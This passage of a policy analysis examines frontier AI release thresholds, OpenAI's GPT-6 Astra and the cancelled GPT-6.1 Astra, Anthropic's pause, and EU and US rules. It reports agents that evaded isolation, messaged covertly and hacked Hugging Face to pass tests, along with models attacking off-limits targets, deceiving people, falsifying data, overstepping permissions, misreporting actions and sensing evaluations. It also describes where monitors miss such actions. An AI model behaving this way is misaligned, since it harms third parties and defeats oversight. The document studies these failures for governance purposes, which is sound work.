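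Other developers' thresholds are hard to compare. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model's help would cause severe additional harm. The same model could therefore be High at OpenAI and below the threshold at Google DeepMind, even if both companies applied their policies correctly.

### A shared minimum trigger

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum for all developers. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed The Last Ones even once within 100 million tokens, with a fixed test setup and number of attempts. Companies could set stricter thresholds of their own. Higher thresholds would cover finding flaws independently and attacking well-protected systems.

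They chose completion because no model before 2026 had managed it, and because "any completion" is harder to dispute than a particular success rate. In their view, the shared trigger would have required both Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards in April, but only OpenAI's own rules did. The comparison shows that a developer without a threshold can face no requirement, but it doesn't show how the companies would have treated the same model, because the two models were probably not equally capable.

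Anterola and colleagues also estimate harm to explain why access matters. Their method resembles the earlier worked example, but they measure harm in dollars and subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They multiply the result by *s*, which is 1 for public API access, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. They start from about $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime costs and estimate that a public API with Mythos Preview's abilities would add $67.9 billion. Limited access would have to remove about 98.5% of that added harm (an *s* of about 0.015) to bring it down to $1 billion, a figure they borrow from California law as a rough reference.

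That precise target deserves little weight because the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves, including the values of *s*. They also ignore the benefits of AI to defenders. Their conclusion that public access is dangerous without strong safeguards holds up better. Even if AI defenses cancelled all the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, $18.25 billion in added harm would remain. With their lowest estimate of cybercrime costs, which is a fifth of the central one, the remainder would still be about $3.7 billion. Both figures still depend on their guesses about how much AI helps serious attackers.

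The trigger doesn't depend on these estimates, but it has other problems. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, the researchers would calculate the range of true success rates consistent with the result and require its lower end to be above zero. But with the method they name, one success always meets that requirement. Near the boundary, the outcome therefore depends largely on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

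The proposed minimum would also have taken effect later than OpenAI's existing threshold. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, although that model never completed The Last Ones. A minimum may reasonably be looser than the strictest company's rule, but developers under commercial pressure could treat it as the normal standard.

Tests also go out of date quickly. For their trigger on finding and exploiting flaws, the researchers suggest a set of 1,507 tasks and put the best success rate on it at about 20%. Anthropic had already reported 83% for Mythos Preview on the full set in April. AISI expects that tests on networks without defenders will stop showing differences between the strongest models, and it is building harder ones. A shared rule would need a procedure for replacing its tests, and someone other than the developers to run that procedure.

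The larger gap is that the proposal does not say what should happen once a model crosses a threshold. Anterola and colleagues intend it as a minimum for setting and auditing thresholds, not as a release rule, so it would not have decided between Project Glasswing and OpenAI's broad release. Choosing between them would require evidence about how often vetting admits the wrong person, how often attackers take over approved accounts, and how well monitoring catches them. Anterola and colleagues warn that some of these figures may not be public. They also note that no existing body could enforce a common minimum, and that California penalizes developers only for breaking their own frameworks.

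## GPT-6 Astra, released after crossing OpenAI's highest cyber threshold

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. Critical is the top level of the company's Preparedness Framework, one above the High rating it gave GPT-5.5. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra because the security around that work was too weak. Astra is a harder test of a conditional rule than the earlier releases because, at the Critical level, OpenAI's conditions also apply during training and testing.

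### What Critical means

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find unknown flaws, called zero-days, of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

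OpenAI requires safeguards during a Critical model's development even if it never plans to release the model. In the earlier notation, internal use is another deployment surface *d*, and the model has to pass there too.

The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Although this sounds like a stop-ship rule, its literal wording ends the halt once OpenAI has written down the standard, and OpenAI decides what the standard contains. OpenAI had not specified these safeguards and controls when it wrote the requirement in April 2025, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

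### The Hugging Face incident

Before OpenAI applied these rules to Astra, other models had done serious damage during internal testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July attack on Hugging Face to a research model that the company never meant to release. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Sol played a smaller part in the attack, and Astra was not involved.

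In May, during training, the agents discovered that they could leave each other notes in a service that supplied them with software packages, although OpenAI meant them to work separately and offline. They later made the service send requests to the internet for them. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the notes or understand their importance. When heavy agent activity crashed the service on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests. By July 8, the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages.

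Many of the agents were stuck on ExploitGym, a test in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents searched other companies' systems for answers. They found exposed Hugging Face login credentials and used them with zero-days to run commands on the company's servers. Most already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it.

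Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that investigated the incident with METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's first alert about the activity came on July 19, eight days after agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI says that its own investigation then traced the attack to its agents and that it notified Hugging Face, but California alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

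A rule tied to public release would not have applied to any of this, because OpenAI was not releasing the research model. The company had also turned off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had underestimated the research model and was not monitoring it. Developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, but here the test itself was the dangerous use. A developer therefore has to contain a model securely before it knows the test result.

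Even the development rule for Critical models started too late to cover the models behind the attack, because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and Astra was the first model it rated Critical. The disputed clause about High cyber models might have covered them if "large-scale internal deployment" includes a test with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI has since lowered the starting point in practice. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now monitors all evaluations that involve tools and all reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

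### From warning to release in 27 days

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including in training. The safeguards were again activated as a precaution, but this time they interrupted the developer's own work.

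Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI was the first leading developer to commit to slowing the release of one of its models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run and a significant number of other Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model on September 3.

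These pauses had different causes and effects. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. It held back the larger runs for longer, but those were for future versions of Astra, so this probably did little to delay the September release. The threshold most clearly affected the internal work that failed the new security requirements. OpenAI reported that meeting those requirements caused great cost and delay, but it did not publish how many days it lost.

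OpenAI also let development continue wherever the new controls were in place. This was sensible, since a total halt would also have prevented OpenAI from testing and fixing the model. But the framework allows it only if OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard requires, and the August announcements list controls with no measure of how good they had to be.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

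The most direct evidence came from laboratory tests on real software, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It built a working attack on a well-protected web browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. In a separate test, it found previously unknown flaws in the core of an operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

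Automated tests and an outside evaluation by Irregular showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| OpenAI: breaking software of the kind used to contain models | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
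| OpenAI: working out how programs function without their source code, best of four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. OpenAI warned that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

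The evidence falls a little short of the definition's wording. The definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI's own experts showed it against one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw Astra find serious zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

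OpenAI could have used those results to argue for a High rating, but it chose the stricter one. This gives some support to the earlier argument about incentives under a conditional rule.

### The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI's headline figure on misuse is that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers attacked the model without the filters used in the finished product, so real attackers should succeed less often.

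The comparison also overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI told other models to write attacks that would get past earlier GPT models, so the older model was bound to do badly. Half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognize the test. Even so, about one attack in 12 worked on the unprotected model.

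OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organizations to test the complete product, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build attacks, and the company added defenses against them. This is a better result than for GPT-5.5, whose safeguards AISI broke in six hours. But the AISI results in Astra's system card concern the model's behavior and reasoning, so they don't show whether AISI could have broken Astra's safeguards too.

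To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI added decoys to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. The decoys were nearby services that held an answer but that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its product safeguards off, targeted the decoys in about 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI designed the test after the July incident and says it did not train Astra on similar decoys.

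Astra's perfect score on the decoys did not carry over to a different AISI simulation, which gave it difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the assignment, for example by slipping malicious code into an open-source project or inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected, correctly, that the environment was simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior.

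Apollo Research had the same difficulty. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest effort setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behavior were not substantial evidence that the model's real tendencies were good or bad.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra changed a safety check on a live system to carry out a user's request. Even at Astra's lower rate, the 10 million yearly tasks in the earlier example would produce about 6,300 flags, although few would come close to severe harm.

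Monitoring is supposed to catch problems that training misses. Inside OpenAI, software checks the model's activity as it works and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

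An hour is much better than the eight days it took in July, and short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to build an attack on an operating system. But the hour is counted only from when the monitor notices something, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### Different protections in ChatGPT, Codex and the API

OpenAI put a similar monitor on the public version of Astra. It checks for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, and its possible responses depend on how the customer accesses the model.

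| Surface | What the monitor can see | What happens when it detects a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | The conversation, the model's reasoning and its actions | The task stops, and the user can sometimes review it and resume |
| Responses API, with linked requests | The same | The task ends |
| Responses API, with unlinked requests | Each request separately | The customer can receive an alert, but the monitor cannot pause the task |
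| Chat Completions API | Nothing, because OpenAI does not apply the monitor there | No intervention by this monitor |

Chat Completions is an older interface where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time, so the risk from unmonitored actions is lower. The third row shows a more important gap. A customer's software can run a long task as a series of unlinked requests, and the monitor then can't connect the steps or stop the task automatically. OpenAI's separate filters against misuse still apply.

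Letting a person review a stopped task is useful because the monitor will sometimes interrupt harmless work. The user is a good judge of whether the agent may delete the user's own files, but may be tempted to let it break into someone else's system to finish the job. OpenAI keeps the monitor running after a task resumes so it can intervene again. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor reacts.

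OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra for advanced security work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company accepted that its limits would block some legitimate defensive work. A small group of testers got access first, and OpenAI planned to add more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its trusted access program.

In OpenAI's tests under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build an attack that proves a flaw is real. Daybreak Blue raised that share to 92%. For simulated attacks on a customer's own systems, it raised the share from 7.4% to 76.9%. Defenders need both kinds of help, but a criminal who took over an approved account would get it too.

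### Dots, the always-on version

On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card to cover "dots", agents that run on Astra and keep working when the user is away. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud. It can handle recurring jobs, contact the user by text message, email or Slack, and delegate work to other agents. OpenAI wrote a new safeguards report for dots, and its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the product separately. A conditional rule should require both steps when a developer puts an approved model into a riskier product.

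OpenAI reported no new tests of dots' underlying hacking or biology abilities and relied on its results for Astra. That seems reasonable for hacking, since the expert tests had already let Astra work for many hours with dozens of helpers. The new tests focused on the risks of leaving an agent alone with a user's accounts. In one, dots received 16,600 malicious emails among 50,000 messages and followed none of the attackers' instructions. In another, OpenAI changed the task or the agent's permissions partway through, and dots behaved acceptably in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which OpenAI explicitly changed a permission.

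The most worrying result came from a test of longer sequences. OpenAI gave dots a first task, several related tasks and a final one, often changing what they were allowed to do without telling them directly. Dots moderately exceeded their authority, for example by carrying information from one job into another, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations, and an agent that handles more tasks has more chances to make a mistake. But the published test stopped at 12 tasks, and a product that runs for months may handle hundreds in a row.

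OpenAI also gave Astra simulated deadlines of up to a year, and most measures changed little. It cautioned that the one-year setting was unlike anything in Astra's training and that the model spent less simulated time on the tasks in that setting. So the evidence supports releasing dots with close monitoring better than it supports any claim about how they behave over a year.

### A standard that OpenAI set and judged itself

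Astra is probably the best example so far of a conditional rule constraining a leading developer. OpenAI acted before it was certain, paused valuable work and accepted a permanent increase in computing use. It also published several results that made its model look worse.

It's hard to know how much the rule contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow down. The threshold warning came less than three weeks after OpenAI had to admit that its models had attacked another company, and OpenAI cites both events as reasons. A developer with the same rule but no embarrassing incident might have interpreted the evidence more leniently or paused less.

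The standard for release is the weakest part of the case. On September 1, OpenAI announced both what a Critical model's safeguards had to achieve and its judgment that Astra's were sufficient. The safeguards had to "robustly prevent" serious misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model, but OpenAI gave no numerical threshold for either requirement. It published the standard only after it had built the safeguards, so outsiders could not tell whether it had written the standard to fit them. OpenAI's 2023 rule capped the risk score at medium after mitigations, which would at least have let outsiders compare a score with a published limit.

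OpenAI could have avoided much of this problem by announcing on August 7 the results it would require, such as a minimum refusal rate, a limit on decoy attacks and a maximum response time. It might have had to revise some of them, since nobody had released a model rated Critical before, but it could have explained each change. The unpublished standard does seem to have constrained OpenAI somewhat, because it shelved the follow-up model, GPT-6.1 Astra, within weeks.

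Who does the judging is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. In either case, OpenAI would have made the final judgement itself.

OpenAI was also changing its rules while Astra waited for release. On August 18, it announced plans to revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI had good reasons to revise the framework. The July attack had shown that serious risks can arise below Critical and before release, and the company's new practices were stricter than the old text in both respects. But the framework had promised an update before a model reached Critical, when OpenAI could have set the standard without a finished product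 waiting for approval.

On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections during research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models without internet access and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has got online. Staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Protections of this kind were missing in July. The new framework itself does not seem to have appeared by early December, three months after Astra's release.

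## GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November 2026 pause, releases that were stopped

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. It also said it had delayed training the next one. No published rule seems to have required either company's decision.

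### Two behavior tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) called this a potentially dangerous combination. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected the model to improve most at working without human help, which is where these two faults matter most.

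Outsiders know that the results got worse but not by how much. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what the two tests meant. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

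OpenAI probably lost less by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have by holding back GPT-6 Astra. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. Still, it gave up a launch because of results it could probably have kept private.

### Whether a rule required the cancellation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes release depend on what a model can do in three main areas: biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. Deception and overstepping are not among them. The closest entries are "Undermining Safeguards" and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that these are only "Research Categories".

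The Preparedness Framework could have blocked the model indirectly. GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have been Critical in cybersecurity like its predecessor, and OpenAI's standard for Critical models requires the company to detect and contain harmful actions by the model. That is harder to show for a model that oversteps more often. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document behind the Midas Project's September complaint, also covers loss of control. But Jain explained the cancellation by comparing the model with its predecessor, and the Preparedness Framework has no rule that a model must behave at least as well as the last one. The most likely explanation is that staff applied an internal standard and OpenAI's leaders accepted their judgement.

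In August, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior (acting as its developers intend) throughout training, and conceded that it needed an approach that went beyond its current written framework. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

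*Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives the fullest description of the new process. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Before staff may use the model outside an isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it does. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, while others replay records of coding work done inside the company. OpenAI runs more alignment tests before public release, and outsiders also test the most capable models. OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

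Alignment tests can now block a release under OpenAI's stated process, even if the model's safeguards against misuse are adequate. But OpenAI seems to have published no pass mark for these tests. The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decision at each stage but is not required to, and a board committee oversees the process.

The previous model's results would be a poor pass mark for a new model. If the two models behave equally well, the new one will score worse on both of two independent tests about a quarter of the time by chance. A developer whose last model behaved badly would also face an easy standard.

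A published limit with a margin for chance would work better, and OpenAI could have based one on GPT-6 Astra's results. In the replay of staff coding tasks before that model's release, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of its responses. On the same number of tasks, the next model would need roughly 50 flags before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase. OpenAI could have announced a limit of 50 before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders could then have checked the result against it.

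### Why bad behavior is different from a dangerous ability

Some tests measure what a model can do when asked, and others what it tends to do on its own. A conditional rule suits the first kind of finding. If a model can write a working cyberattack, the developer can add filters and account checks that limit criminals' access to that ability while still letting vetted defenders use it.

A tendency to deceive users or exceed their instructions is more like a software bug. Fixing it takes nothing away from honest users, and a hold on the release can end when the developer has a version that behaves better.

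It also weakens the safeguards. An agent that asks before spending money, respects its permissions and reports truthfully does part of the safety work itself. If it oversteps more often, people have more dangerous actions to catch. Misreporting those actions compounds the problem, because people then catch a smaller share of them.

In the earlier agent example, the model's own actions caused 0.008 serious harms a year over 10 million tasks. Suppose the next model oversteps twice as often, in two tasks per million, and hides it well enough that the safeguards miss two-fifths of these actions instead of one-fifth. The yearly figure is then

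10,000,000 × 0.000002 × 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.032,

which is four times as high and more than three times the limit of 0.01. To keep this model, the developer would have to cut the missed share from 0.4 to 0.125, and that leaves no room for any misuse by people.

Baronchelli compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose maker knows that the brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports stopping the release, but every current model occasionally fails in this way, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released. A developer therefore has to decide how much bad behavior is too much. Engineers rarely face this decision with a bug that leaks user data.

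It is also hard to confirm that the fault is gone. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the cause in place, so the developer needs evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. OpenAI describes three methods in *How we measure alignment* (2026): fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. It concedes that each has limits. One difficulty it discusses is that models may realize they are being tested.

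### Whether monitoring can contain a misbehaving model

OpenAI has sometimes dealt with bad behavior by adding safeguards. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. Before restoring limited access, it also trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, began monitoring whole sequences of its actions, and gave users more control. According to OpenAI, improvements on the new tests led to safer behavior in real use.

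This is how a conditional rule is supposed to work, and it is a reason not to cancel a model permanently after one bad result. But OpenAI changed both the model and the monitoring, so the case doesn't show that monitoring alone would have been enough. OpenAI published this account in July, the same month that agents it was not monitoring attacked Hugging Face.

日本時事新聞 reports that on September 20 an agent in training found a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The improved monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The work stopped two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent blocks.

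Detection was far quicker than in July, but the human response took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had aimed for in August. OpenAI now shuts down a research model automatically when it gets online, which removes that delay for one kind of breach. Deciding whether an agent has exceeded a customer's vague instructions is harder to automate.

Monitoring works best where the developer controls the model's whole environment. OpenAI keeps research models in isolation because it doesn't think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. After public release, a model has even more users and settings, and OpenAI relies more on it behaving well. OpenAI's monitor can't stop a task on some API connections.

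The consequences of a finding about a model's behavior should therefore depend on how the model would be used. A developer could reasonably keep studying a model like GPT-6.1 Astra in isolation while refusing to release it as an agent. A chat version without tools would have fewer ways to overstep, although it could still mislead users. If the developer published the weights, it could not rely on monitoring as a safeguard.

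Good monitoring could justify releasing an agent despite a worse test result, but only if the monitoring caught the behavior without relying on the model's honesty. A log of network connections meets that requirement better than the model's own report. Reading the model's reasoning falls in between, since it helps only if the model writes down its intentions. The developer would also have to test groups of agents because, as Baronchelli pointed out, tests of one agent can't always predict what many will do together.

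### What Anthropic paused on November 30

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company and its rivals needed to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes Anthropic's new measures as voluntary and unilateral. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. The measures came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

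News reports sometimes confused the measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a release. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) explains that the delay until at least January applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and that no security incident prompted it.

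| Measure | When it ends | Does it depend on safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining of the next model by at least six weeks | January at the earliest, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety and security progress | Only after the minimum delay |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | When the classifiers that block misuse are good enough | Yes |
| Wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | After 14 days | No |

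Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had limited internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

The release pause is a conditional release rule in practice. Anthropic held back its models while it improved safeguards it judged inadequate. Amodei said the classifiers were below "the standard that we believe more capable models require", which gives outsiders nothing to measure. Johnson quotes similar language about the training delay, which Anthropic may extend if it is "not satisfied" with its progress.

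Anthropic could set a measurable condition for resuming releases, because it already measures how long red-teamers take to find serious jailbreaks. For example, it could require 95% confidence that they find fewer than one per 2,000 hours. That would take about 6,000 hours of attacks without a serious jailbreak, which 50 full-time testers could complete in three weeks. The result would apply only to testers of similar skill using similar methods, but the public would at least know what Anthropic required.

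The 14-day wait is the easiest measure to check if Anthropic discloses the dates and which models count as advancing the frontier. It is also the measure least tied to safety findings, because it ends on schedule whatever staff discover. The wait gives staff time to find a problem, but they would then need some other reason to stop.

### How much the delays slow development

*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies the pace of AI development, models the six-week training delay. It estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. A small effect is plausible because researchers can keep improving their methods while the large training run waits, and other companies continue their own work. The estimate doesn't measure how much Anthropic's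 security or alignment will improve in the meantime, which was the purpose of the delay.

A similar calculation shows what the 14-day wait might do. If a new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one, using the old model for 14 more days sets the company back by

14 × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

A company loses about 1.3 days if the new model speeds up its research by 10%, and seven days if the model doubles its speed. The wait therefore slows a company most when AI is accelerating its research most, which fits Amodei's aim of preventing AI systems from rapidly building better versions of themselves without human guidance. But the loss cannot exceed 14 days per model, and Amodei presents the wait as only a small first step.

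Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's wider strategy in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He accepts that careful work can solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also argues that by staying in the lead, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race, even if it also encourages them to copy its safety practices.

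Critics of both companies were more troubled by who made the decisions. Jackson credited OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but thought a private company should not have that responsibility. Barez welcomed the cancellation and asked for independent oversight. After Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) had objected to self-regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while preparing to go public.

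Amodei prefers blocking training and deployment until matching safeguards exist over limiting computing power for AI research, because requiring safeguards gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to that of its employees. They may be able to judge whether the classifiers have improved enough, but Anthropic still decides whether to resume releases.

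## Release conditions in law and in proposed law

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic paused its releases voluntarily, and either company can reverse its decision without a public official's consent. A law can address this by making a company keep the promises it publishes, or by setting the condition for release and having someone outside the company judge whether a model meets it. California and New York chose the first approach. Two of the three main bills in Congress take the second, and the European Union's rules have elements of both.

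| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | In use, voluntary | Requires safeguards and forbids release while the risk is unacceptable | The developer, though the Commission can intervene |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Requires the developer to publish and follow its own rules | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Requires the developer to publish and follow its own rules | The developer |
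| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Blocks release until the developer has approval | A new federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Requires models to meet government standards | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Sets no binding federal safety standards | The developer, unless the government blocks the model |

### The EU's risk-acceptance step

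The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The Act gives few details, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead in drafting a Code of Practice that developers can sign. The chairs of the group that drafted the Safety and Security chapter call the Code "a voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signing is a convenient way to show compliance with the Act, but a company that declines, as Meta did in 2025, still has to comply.

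Under Commitment 4 of the chapter, a signatory decides "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using a model. For each main risk, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the signatory to define measurable tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The signatory then explains and justifies how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

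The developer must also add a safety margin to allow for abilities that improve after testing, abilities the tests miss, and safeguards that people get around. In the first worked example, the API caused an estimated 0.004 serious harms a year, below the limit of 0.01. If the developer tripled that estimate as its margin, the result would be 0.012 and the API would fail. The Code requires only that the margin be appropriate and leaves its size to the developer.

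If the risk is unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that it soon will be, the developer must fix this before proceeding. It must keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This conditional release rule applies to development and internal use as well as to sales. The rule for proceeding has no exception for a developer whose rivals are less careful.

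However, the developer defines the tiers, chooses the margin and makes the judgement. It sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the market, but it doesn't have to wait for the office's approval.

### Similarly safe models and open weights

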